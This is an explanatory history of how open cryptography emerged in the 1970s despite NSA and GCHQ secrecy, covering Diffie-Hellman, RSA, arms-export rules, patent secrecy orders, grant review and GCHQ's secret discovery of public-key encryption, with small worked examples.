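# Government secrecy, export controls and intelligence agencies in the rise of open cryptography

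## Who controlled cryptography before the 1970s, and what changed

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages private and prove who sent them when other people can intercept or alter them. For most of its history, governments held the advanced knowledge in the field and used it to protect their own messages and read those of other states. In the 1970s, researchers at universities and companies in the United States began to publish their work on it, founding open cryptography, which is encryption research that anyone can read and check. Open cryptography now protects bank transfers and most web traffic. American and British agencies tried at various times to slow, steer and exploit this research, and some of their tools, including export controls, have since reappeared in the regulation of AI models.

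### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure that turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The procedure takes a second input, the key, and anyone with the right key can reverse it. The Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so A becomes D. If the number of places is the key, two correspondents can change it without changing the procedure. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, wrote that separating the key from the procedure became important with the invention of the telegraph. An enemy who stole a cipher machine would learn the general system but still could not read messages sent under new keys. Cryptographers have since assumed that the opponent knows everything except the key.

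Such an opponent can always try every key in turn, a method called exhaustive key search. A modern key is a string of bits, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A machine that tries a million keys a second needs about 13 days to run through all 40-bit keys and about 2,300 years to run through all 56-bit keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, uses 56-bit keys, and 40 bits was a common limit for products that American firms could sell abroad. Because doubling the length of a key squares the number of trials, Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, thought that the codemaker could always stay ahead of the codebreaker, however fast computers became.

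Key length only sets an upper limit on a cipher's strength, though. A cipher that replaces each letter using a scrambled alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet a hobbyist can break it with a pencil by counting letters, because some are much more common than others (e makes up about 13 percent of English text). Diffie and Hellman pointed out that even the sixteenth-century algebraist Cardano had taken a huge number of keys for proof of security. The one-time pad is the only practical cipher that has been proven secure, but it needs as much random key as there is message, which restricts it to uses like spy traffic and the hot line between Moscow and Washington. For other ciphers, the accepted test was an attack by skilled codebreakers under conditions that favoured them. They might have matching samples of plaintext and ciphertext (a known-plaintext attack) or choose the plaintexts themselves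 (a chosen-plaintext attack). In 1970 nearly all skilled codebreakers worked for governments, so an outsider who wanted to know whether a cipher was secure had hardly anyone else to ask.

All the ciphers then in public use were shared-key ciphers, in which the sender and receiver use the same secret key. They had to exchange that key beforehand, by courier or registered mail. This was practical for an embassy but harder for a commercial network, because n users form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each pair needs its own key. A thousand users would need 499,500 keys. Public-key encryption, which appeared in 1976, gives each user two related keys. Other people encrypt messages to the user with the public key, which can be listed in a directory, and the user decrypts them with the private key, which he or she keeps secret.

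### The state monopoly

The historian Kahn traced secrecy about codes to the "black chambers" of the Renaissance, offices that opened letters and broke codes. In that period, Venice's Council of Ten could put to death any cryptologist who betrayed secrets. The United States passed laws in 1933 and 1950 that made revealing official cryptologic secrets punishable by fines and prison. The public did not learn of the Allies' success against German ciphers in the Second World War until nearly 30 years after the war ended.

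Governments had practical reasons for this secrecy. A government that explains how it solved a message teaches others to build better ciphers, and even a hint that it solved one may prompt them to change the cipher they have. Kahn thought the second fear was exaggerated. Japan kept its principal diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. When two American defectors listed broken codes in 1960, several of the countries using them also made no changes. But more cautious states did replace their systems on suspicion, and an agency cannot know in advance how a given state will react.

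There was little cryptographic work outside government to suppress. Businesses sometimes used codes but almost never broke those of competitors, and Kahn estimated that the remaining private cryptologists were a few hundred puzzle hobbyists. The government's monopoly was stronger in codebreaking than in invention. Diffie and Hellman noted that four amateurs had separately invented the rotor machine, the most prominent cipher device of the century. The American mathematician Claude Shannon had also published a theory of secrecy systems in a telephone company's journal in 1949.

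### Two tasks in one agency

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), established in 1952, held this monopoly. The agency both reads foreign communications and protects American ones. These tasks conflict whenever a good cipher becomes public, because a bank in Chicago can use it against wiretappers, but so can a foreign ministry whose cables the NSA has been reading.

Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994) wrote *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Their ten-member panel included both an NSA official and Whitfield Diffie, so its account of the conflict is one both sides could accept. They wrote that the United States may gain more from intercepting communications than any other country and also has the most to lose from interception. They also noted that most of the world's traffic at the time was unencrypted,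 which let an agency sort it in real time and keep the few messages of interest. Even a weak cipher disrupts this sorting if it is widely used, because the agency might be able to break any given message but can't tell which ones are worth the effort. On this account, the agency had an interest in keeping encryption rare as well as weak.

The defensive task also addressed a real threat. Telephone companies had moved long-distance calls onto microwave links, and Kahn cited a study for the White House that estimated the equipment to intercept them would cost around $60,000. Computers could then pick out the calls to chosen numbers. According to Landau and colleagues, Soviet agents in the 1970s systematically listened to thousands of business calls that IBM executives made on the company's own microwave network.

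Americans had some reason to doubt whether the NSA should protect them. According to Kahn, congressional investigators found in 1974 and 1975 that it had listened to the conversations of 1,650 Americans and intercepted millions of private telegrams. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, also both reads foreign traffic and secures British communications, and it faces the same conflict.

A third body, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), had neither task. It was a civilian agency in the Commerce Department and became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. *The Data Encryption Standard*, a history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1987), traces its authority over computer standards to the Brooks Act of 1965, which let it set rules for the computers that federal agencies buy and use. These standards also affect products sold outside government.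 Makers hesitate to build in an algorithm that NIST has not approved, because customers want systems that work together, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) explained in Stanford's alumni magazine. The bureau studied the government's computer-security needs from 1968, and in 1972 it decided to publish a standard cipher for unclassified data. Some of the staff of its new security programme had come from the NSA, and the bureau relied on that agency's codebreakers for expertise, including a judgment of how strong the cipher was.

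### Why research opened in the 1970s

The new demand for encryption came from machines that exchanged data over telephone lines. A thief could copy an electronic file from a distant terminal, without having to reach a cabinet as he would for a paper one. Banks were particularly worried that someone might tap the wire between a cash dispenser and the central computer and learn the signals that made the dispenser pay out. The average dispenser held $20,000. IBM developed ciphers for this purpose, and one of its designs became DES. Meanwhile, cheap digital hardware had made good encryption affordable for businesses.

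The NSA was slow to see the commercial market for encryption. Bobby Ray Inman, who became its director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the only early buyers he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers. Academics' interest in the subject puzzled him, so he travelled to California to ask about it. Martin Hellman and others at Stanford told him that commercial computer systems would need protection that the government would not supply.

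The size of the need at the time is less clear. Inman recalled that adoption ran far behind what he had feared and that for years strong systems were available but not in demand. Kahn wrote in 1979 that half a dozen firms were already making DES chips, and he expected the chips to sell. Both may be right, since Inman was watching foreign traffic and Kahn was watching banks. In either case, the researchers of 1976 were working largely from a forecast of need that proved correct.

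### What Diffie and Hellman proposed

*New Directions in Cryptography*, by Diffie and Hellman, appeared in an electrical engineering journal in November 1976. It described two ways for strangers to talk privately over an open line without a courier.

The first was public-key encryption. Each user generates a public key and a private key. A message locked with one opens only with the other, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. Diffie and Hellman stated the properties such a system must have but had no practical example. They worked through one based on matrix multiplication but called it useless, because an attacker needed too little extra effort compared with a legitimate user. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT supplied a workable system, RSA, in 1977.

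The second way, which did work, lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers in public. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. The users openly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. Alice picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 17. Bob does the same with his secret number, 3, and publishes 10. Alice then raises Bob's 10 to the power of 7, and Bob raises Alice's 17 to the power of 3. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 but, as far as anyone knew, would have to recover one of the secret numbers to find the key.

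He can do so by trial and error with numbers this small. Diffie and Hellman calculated that, for a 200-bit prime, a legitimate user needs at most 400 multiplications, while the best attack they knew needed about 10³⁰ operations. They acknowledged that they had no proof that a faster attack was impossible. Mathematicians later found better methods, so current systems use much longer primes.

The same two-key idea yields signatures. If Alice transforms a message with her private key, anyone can reverse the step with her public key and see that only she could have made it. Bob can check her signature but cannot forge it. With a shared key, either party could have produced the message, so an electronic contract would be weak evidence in a dispute.

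Diffie and Hellman also warned that a designer could build a "trap-door cipher", which resists everyone except those who know a secret from its design, then sell it and read the buyer's messages. They compared it to a combination lock, which the owner opens by knowing the combination rather than by skill. They saw little evidence that such ciphers existed, but advised readers to remember the possibility when accepting a system from a possible opponent. Later writers usually call this kind of secret access a back door.

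GCHQ staff had already discovered public-key encryption in secret, but nobody outside the agencies could build on their work. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, credits Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper with introducing the idea and laying the foundation for most security protocols in regular use. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA at the time regarded the key-exchange technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had worked without access to secret material. The 1976 paper ended by inviting others into a field that a "nearly total government monopoly" had discouraged people from entering.

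The disputes that followed have lasted five decades, and the most recent concerns AI models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known US use of export-control powers against a specific frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

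| Year | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1970 | James Ellis of GCHQ argues in a secret paper that public-key encryption is possible |
| 1975 | NBS proposes IBM's cipher as a standard, with a shorter key that the NSA had recommended |
| 1976 | Diffie and Hellman publish *New Directions in Cryptography* |
| 1977 | An NSA employee warns an engineering society that its cryptography papers may break arms-export rules |
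| 1978 | The US patent commissioner imposes secrecy orders on two encryption inventions and then lifts them |
| 1981 | An academic study group recommends that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA |
| 1987 | Congress puts NBS, rather than the NSA, in charge of civilian computer-security standards |
| 1990 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir present differential cryptanalysis, which the designers of DES had kept secret |
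| 1993 | The White House announces the Clipper chip, with copies of its keys in government hands |
| 1997 | GCHQ makes its early discovery of public-key encryption public |
| 2000 | The US government loosens most of its limits on exporting strong encryption |
| 2006 | NIST standardises Dual_EC, a random-number generator with a possible back door |
| 2013 | Newspapers report on leaked NSA documents about weakening encryption standards, and NIST advises against Dual_EC |
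| 2015 | Researchers break web connections by forcing them back to the weak export keys of the 1990s |
| 2026 | The US government restricts foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models |

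## Attempts to restrain publication through arms rules, secrecy orders and grants

In 1977 no American law gave the NSA power over encryption research by people who had never seen classified material. Publishing official cryptologic secrets was a crime, but Diffie and Hellman had not used any. In nuclear research, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act let the government classify any American's work that it thought would endanger atomic secrets, and such information became known as "born classified". Inman, who took over the NSA in July 1977, wanted similar authority over cryptography. After a nine-month study, the House Committee on Government Operations reported in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that no existing law, policy or regulation gave the agency control of such research. The NSA and its employees instead tried to use powers over arms exports, patents and research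 grants, which Congress and the executive had created for other purposes.

Much of the evidence about the NSA's side comes from its own historians. *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, an article on this period, appeared in an internal NSA journal in spring 1996. The agency released it in 2021 but withheld the author's name, as LWN's *Security quote of the week* (2021) noted. A longer NSA history of the Cold War, now partly declassified, relies on that article for much of its account. The historians wrote for colleagues and recorded failures and internal quarrels, but outsiders can't check most of their work against the files.

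### Arms rules and the Meyer letter

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which implement the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, require a State Department licence to export any item on the US Munitions List. The department can refuse a licence for reasons of world peace, national security or foreign policy. In the 1970s the list included speech scramblers and cryptographic devices as well as weapons. It also covered technical data about these items, even if unclassified. American firms exported only $800,000 worth of cryptographic devices in the 1978 fiscal year, nearly all of them for scrambling speech.

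The arms export rules exempted information that was already public, but it was unclear whether an author needed a licence to publish new information. Journals have foreign subscribers and conferences have foreign visitors, so if reaching them counted as export, a researcher would need the State Department's permission to publish a paper on ciphers.

Joseph Meyer read the rules this way. In July 1977 he wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published *New Directions in Cryptography*. The society was planning a symposium at Cornell University that would include papers on encryption. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution under laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles, without naming Hellman. He signed as an ordinary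 member and gave only his home address. Reporters for the journal *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. Corrigan-Gibbs recounts that Hellman had earlier tried to avoid such a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. Schwartz found that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the executive order on classified information applied to the work. The arms law was harder to rule out, because under a broad reading a talk about an algorithm could count as an export. Schwartz doubted that a prosecution on that basis would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, and he advised that Hellman and his students could legally publish. He added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him.

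Two of the papers were by Hellman's graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who would normally have presented them. Schwartz advised against it because the students were not Stanford employees, so the university would have had more trouble justifying their legal costs, and because a long trial would have harmed a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Both wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 Hellman read the papers while the students stood silently on the stage. By his account to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he told the audience to treat the words as the student's in every respect except the legal one. The government took no action.

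It was unclear at the time whether Meyer had spoken for his employer. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, investigated and concluded in April 1978 that he had written on his own initiative and that no NSA official had prompted him. According to the NSA history, he did act on his own, but the agency was "hunting diligently" for a way to keep cryptography from going public, and Meyer was advocating the use of ITAR to stop publication, one of several ideas under discussion. The Senate's finding about the letter is therefore probably right, but the NSA was considering the policy that Meyer was threatening to apply.

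The government's own lawyers also thought the threat was legally weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sent an opinion to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. It concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it imposed a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking, on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. The office thought that prepublication review, in which a government agency sees a manuscript before it appears, might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards.

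Inman disagreed, as did the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department. He pointed to *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 case about unlicensed exports of technical data on rocket and missile parts. The appeals court had read the arms rules narrowly, to cover data with a significant relation to specific items on the munitions list, and then rejected a First Amendment challenge to them. The Office of Legal Counsel replied in August 1978 that the ruling supported controls on blueprints used to make military equipment, but did not settle whether the government could control ideas. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), a law student's study, also found the restraint unconstitutional, partly because the rules did not require a court to review a refusal.

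The 1978 opinion had little immediate effect because it did not bind the NSA and the government did not publish it. A House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980. Inman had already said in a January 1979 speech that he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptologic work in the United States or on exporting the publications. But a State Department clarification in February 1980 suggested that some advanced algorithms might still fall under the arms rules. That same month, the Commerce Department invoked its separate export regulations to bar foreign scientists from a computer technology conference in California. It relented after the State Department intervened, but set conditions on what technical data could be shared at the meeting.

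No author was prosecuted after the Meyer letter. The House Committee on Government Operations thought that the risk to researchers came less from known enforcement than from vague rules and the NSA's repeated warnings. The Senate committee found no harassment of scientists but said that the uncertainty did not help creative scholarly work. Courts did not rule on how the regulations applied to cryptographers until the 1990s, in lawsuits over exporting source code.

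### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a much clearer power. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The Patent Office can question the agency's request but cannot refuse it. The law applies even to private inventors who have never worked for the government. Officials on the board that handled most such requests called these inventors "John Does".

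There were 4,109 secrecy orders in force at the start of 1978. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested.

In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much American academic research, had supported the work. In April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order, under which he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the principles of his device to anyone except federal agents. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein,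 1982), the Patent Office did not tell him why it had imposed the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew the order in June.

Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. He told *Science* that middle managers at the NSA had requested it although the material had already appeared in open literature and so could not be classified. He rejected the charge that the agency had interfered with academic freedom. He argued that an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the idea only for profit, and that Davida would not have faced a secrecy order if he had published in a journal. The House committee disputed the claim about profit, since a patent holder can let the public use an invention for free. Inman was right that the law did not cover journal articles, but this was also its main weakness as a way to control research.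 Academics could avoid an order by publishing first, so the law restricted those who had shown their work to the government.

The second case, a voice scrambler, is harder to explain as a mistake. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle designed an inexpensive device for scrambling radio conversations, which they planned to sell. They applied for a patent in October 1977, and the NSA's senior staff considered the application the following April. The staff disagreed, according to a passage from *NSA Comes Out of the Closet* quoted in a reader's comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (2021). The directorates for research and engineering and for communications security thought the invention should not be secret. The scrambler used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over a wide range of frequencies. Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, noted that many unclassified systems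 already used the technique and thought it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate, which was responsible for foreign intelligence, considered the device dangerous and wanted a secrecy order.

Inman sided with operations, telling *Science* that when his reviewers were uncertain, the agency should "err on the side of national security". Under this rule, disagreement among them was enough to silence a private inventor, even if most of the directorates involved saw no need for secrecy.

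The Patent Office told the inventors that the Army was behind the order, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, but government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible. When their lawyers made no progress, the inventors went to *Science*, which reported the case on 8 September 1978. The government lifted the order in October. As the comment on Schneier's blog points out, applicants had one year from their first filing to claim that filing date abroad, so the inventors might have lost their foreign patents if the order had lasted longer.

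After these cases, Inman required a board of senior NSA employees to agree before the agency asked for an order. He told Congress in 1980 that the agency had cancelled 62 orders in one recent year and had only seven left. Six of those covered inventions from the 1930s, including four by William Friedman, the Army's leading cryptologist. The law did not change, and the Patent Office still had to impose any order the agency asked for. But both 1978 orders ended within about half a year, once the public learned of them.

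### Review of research grants

Grants gave the NSA a chance to learn about research before it began. In June 1975, an NSF-funded scientist who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field and asked the foundation's lawyers whether this was true. They replied within a week that they could find no such law and that the NSA's legal office knew of none.

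On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and made the claim in a different form, suggesting that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. He told them he had already checked. One of them later remarked that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them proposals for technical comment, but he would not accept secret reviews that advised against a grant without saying why. In a note for the files he wrote that giving the NSA such a large domestic role, which might extend to banking and the mail, needed serious debate at a much higher level than his.

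The NSA and the NSF then described their agreement differently. Corry wrote to thank the NSF for cooperating in "considering the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, Weingarten's superior, told his own managers that he had not agreed to do this and did not feel qualified to judge security. In November 1977 he set out the terms in a letter to Corry. The NSF would send the NSA proposals on cryptology for its information. It would treat any NSA comments as ordinary reviews, and applicants could ask for unsigned copies.

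Pierce concluded that the NSA had gained control of NSF funding for cryptology through these arrangements. The letters do not support such a strong claim, since they show the foundation repeatedly limiting the agency's role. The Senate committee found that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to withhold grants. That finding seems generous, since the agency's officials had claimed an authority that didn't exist during this period. The House committee was blunter and wrote of a tendency to make "exaggerated claims of authority", though it had not tried to determine whether this was deliberate policy or the work of individual employees.

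Reviewers could also miss an important idea in a short proposal. The NSA had read the application from Ron Rivest of MIT that led to RSA. According to the NSA history, it was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment. The agency still regarded the technique as secret, because government cryptologists had found it several years earlier. The Office of Naval Research had also helped fund Rivest's work. Inman visited its director to secure a promise that it would coordinate future grants like this with the NSA.

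The NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, took a friendlier approach. In September 1978 he suggested that the NSA spend two or three million dollars a year on unclassified university research, which would let the NSF reduce its own spending in the field. Inman found the idea "most attractive" and welcomed the chance to manage such research.

The NSA tried to begin funding academic cryptography in the summer of 1980 with proposals from Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman. On 14 August an NSF official phoned Adleman to say the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official said it was an "interagency matter". *Science* reported that this was apparently the first time the NSF had refused money for reasons unrelated to a proposal's merit. Inman called Adleman the next day and offered NSA funding for the work. Adleman said he would not take the agency's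 money in the present climate, and wondered what would happen if it wanted to classify his results and he refused.

Inman said publicly that the NSA simply wanted to fund good research. But in letters to the NSF that July and August, according to Wallerstein, he had written that the NSA had decided the probable results, "if openly published", would seriously harm national security. The two explanations are compatible, because an agency that pays for research can attach conditions to its publication. They also suggest that Adleman was right to ask what the conditions would be.

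The NSF eventually funded Adleman on 9 December 1980, with a new clause in his award letter. He had to tell the foundation immediately about any results that might require classification, and withhold them from publication for up to 60 days while it reviewed them. If the government classified the results, he had to help secure all related notes and papers. The clause relied on the researcher to recognise a dangerous result, which was difficult for someone without access to secret work because he could not know which of his ideas the NSA already used or feared.

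MIT objected to the wording for Rivest's grant. The institute already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment, and it thought the clause was unnecessary and broke its own research policy. The two sides agreed on different terms, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters. The NSA also started its own programme of unclassified grants and made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year. Hellman was one of the first applicants.

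Both researchers whose proposals had worried the NSA thus received public money without giving up the right to publish. But funding agencies often do not have to explain a rejection, as Corrigan-Gibbs notes, so the published record can't show whether the NSA's concerns led other researchers to lose grants or decide not to apply.

### From a draft law to voluntary review

During these disputes, Inman looked for a more general solution. A panel of senior NSA staff gave him three options in the winter of 1977–78. He could do nothing, seek new legislation or persuade companies and universities to cooperate. One group at the agency wanted to do nothing, because any public debate would remind foreign governments, particularly poorer ones, that their ciphers were weak.

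Inman first tried legislation. The agency's chief lawyer, Daniel Silver, drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, and violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The NSA history calls the draft "basically dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was giving the Commerce Department a larger role in protecting unclassified information. Hellman thought such a law would be hard to enforce, because researchers would give a hundred talks about a result before submitting it for publication.

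With only persuasion left, Inman spent an hour at Berkeley in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors. Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger and to say how they would deal with it. The discussion turned to possible compromises, and the faculty asked for a mediator that both sides could trust. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, took on the task and in 1980 set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by their professional societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

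None of the group's members obtained a security clearance for the work, so they could not examine the danger they had to judge. At first they did not want to be bound by national security restrictions, but they eventually accepted the need for some as a working assumption. The House committee complained that they had taken on faith "unnameable threats to national security". It also noted that in September 1980 the public members still had no copy of the Justice Department's opinion, which bore directly on what they could lawfully recommend.

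The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was needed. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Under the scheme it proposed in 1981, the NSA would consult the technical societies and decide which research areas to cover. It would then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part, and neither authors nor journals had to follow the advice.

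Davida, whose invention the government had made secret three years earlier, cast the only dissenting vote. He did not think anyone could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. His fears had some basis, since the agency had sought a law imposing compulsory controls before it turned to persuasion.

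Hellman voted in favour. According to the NSA history, he and other academics had come to accept that their work raised a legitimate security concern. The agency's historians had an obvious reason to prefer this account, but Hellman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he regretted his conduct in the earlier dispute, when he had followed his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

### How the scheme worked and how it ended

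By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that all parties were satisfied with how those cases ended. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, gives a lower figure of 25 papers, handled "without mishap". Either number is large for a field that then had a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year.

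The small number of objections may show that the NSA used its position with restraint, as the agency's historians believed. They wrote that it asked for very few changes and that authors could make most of them easily. But the small number also suggests that most open research posed little danger, as the researchers had said all along. The figures leave out any authors who did not submit a paper or who dropped a topic to avoid trouble.

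The NSA itself was not fully satisfied. It worried that a single "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could slip through and do serious damage, and that this would become more likely as more researchers entered the field. It also disliked having security review and journal review happen together. The agency was partly concerned about American codes. Its engineers were designing equipment to last until 2030, and some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War. The agency often extended the life of old equipment with small modifications, so a new theoretical result could expose many systems that it could not quickly replace.

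The fear was reasonable, but the review scheme could do little about it. When an author sent a manuscript to the NSA, the journal's editors and referees already had it, and the author could ignore the agency's advice. The two most obvious breakthroughs had also been published before the scheme existed. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people then wrote to MIT for a copy of the full report.

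Openness had security benefits. Wallerstein noted that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by altering the data of banks and businesses, and that strong commercial encryption was one defence. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the 1982 study of scientific secrecy for which he wrote concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

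Secrecy orders continued after the voluntary scheme began. According to the NSA history, the agency helped to lift a later order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Shamir thanked it for the help. The history does not name the invention, but it was probably zero-knowledge identification, a method of proving that one knows a secret without revealing it. If so, the NSA had moved from requesting secrecy orders on academic work to helping an academic get one lifted.

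Pierce had already judged the scheme a failure in 1984 and called for a law to authorise limited prepublication review. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it was in use for about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so rapidly. Although he was recalling events from many years earlier, his account fits the conditions in which the scheme began, when one agency could read the papers of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other. It was much harder to keep up with a field that had spread through the computer industry, or to persuade everyone in it to take part.

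By 2014 Inman had changed his mind about what the NSA's priorities should have been. The theft of some F-35 fighter jet designs had shown him how much damage weak security outside government could do. He said that if he faced the same choice again, he would worry less about protecting the agency's ability to collect intelligence and would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect both company and government secrets.

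## Public-key encryption discovered in secret at GCHQ

Three cryptologists at GCHQ were the first to find public-key encryption, which they called "non-secret encryption". They worked for the Communications-Electronic Security Group, the part of GCHQ that supplied codes to the British government and armed forces. James Ellis had shown by January 1970 that such encryption was possible, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ did not make their work public until 1997.

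### Ellis's proof that it was possible

In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the many keys that secure communication required. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, that nobody looked for a way to do without shared keys because it seemed obvious that a recipient had to know something an interceptor didn't, or the interceptor could read the message too.

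A wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories changed Ellis's mind. It described a way to protect telephone speech in which the recipient adds noise to the line while the other person talks. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows what he added and can subtract it. The two people share no secret beforehand. Ellis saw that the scheme works because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

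He then wondered whether ordinary encrypted text could work the same way. The question came to him in bed one night, and he found a proof within a few minutes. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, started from the fact that any cipher machine is equivalent to a table listing an output for every input. He imagined three such tables, which everyone could have, including the interceptor:

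1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result. In modern terms, the random number is the private key and the result is the public key.
2. The sender looks up the public key and the message together in the second table, and sends back the entry he finds there. This is the ciphertext.
3. The recipient looks up the ciphertext and his private key in the third table, which gives him the message.

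The third table can always be filled in so that the last step works. If the entries in the first two are in random order, the interceptor can only search through them, and 100-bit messages and keys would give him about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

The second table would need 2²⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build the system. Ellis stressed that he had shown only that it was possible in theory, meaning that no mathematical law ruled it out. He also noticed a weakness that later systems shared. An interceptor can encrypt a guess at the message and see whether the result matches the intercepted text, so the sender has to pad predictable messages with random material.

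GCHQ's chief mathematician had seen the idea in 1969. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) reports that he found no objection in principle but could not think how to implement it or what to use it for. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem between 1970 and 1973 without a useful result.

### Cocks's scheme beside RSA

Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. In Chalkdust's interview *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said that his mentor described the problem to him one afternoon, within six weeks of his starting the job, and that he worked out the basis of a solution at home that night. He needed a calculation that was easy to do but hard to reverse, and he chose multiplying two large primes. He thought it helped that he did not know how many colleagues had already failed.

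*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a scheme in which the recipient multiplies two secret primes and gives the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Only someone who knows the two primes can feasibly reverse this. In RSA, which dates from April 1977, the recipient also publishes a second number, and the sender raises the message to that power instead. The table below shows the number 20 sent by both methods, using the primes 11 and 17, which are far too small for real use.

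| Step | Cocks, 1973 | RSA, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 187 (11 × 17) | 187 and a chosen exponent, here 3 |
| Encrypting 20 | 20¹⁸⁷ ÷ 187 leaves remainder 92 | 20³ ÷ 187 leaves remainder 146 |
| Finding the private exponent | 3 for the prime 17, since 11 × 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16; also 3 for the prime 11, since 17 × 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10 | 107, since 3 × 107 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 160 (10 × 16) |
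| Decrypting | 92³ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 17 and 9 when divided by 11; 20 is the only number below 187 that does both | 146¹⁰⁷ ÷ 187 leaves remainder 20 |

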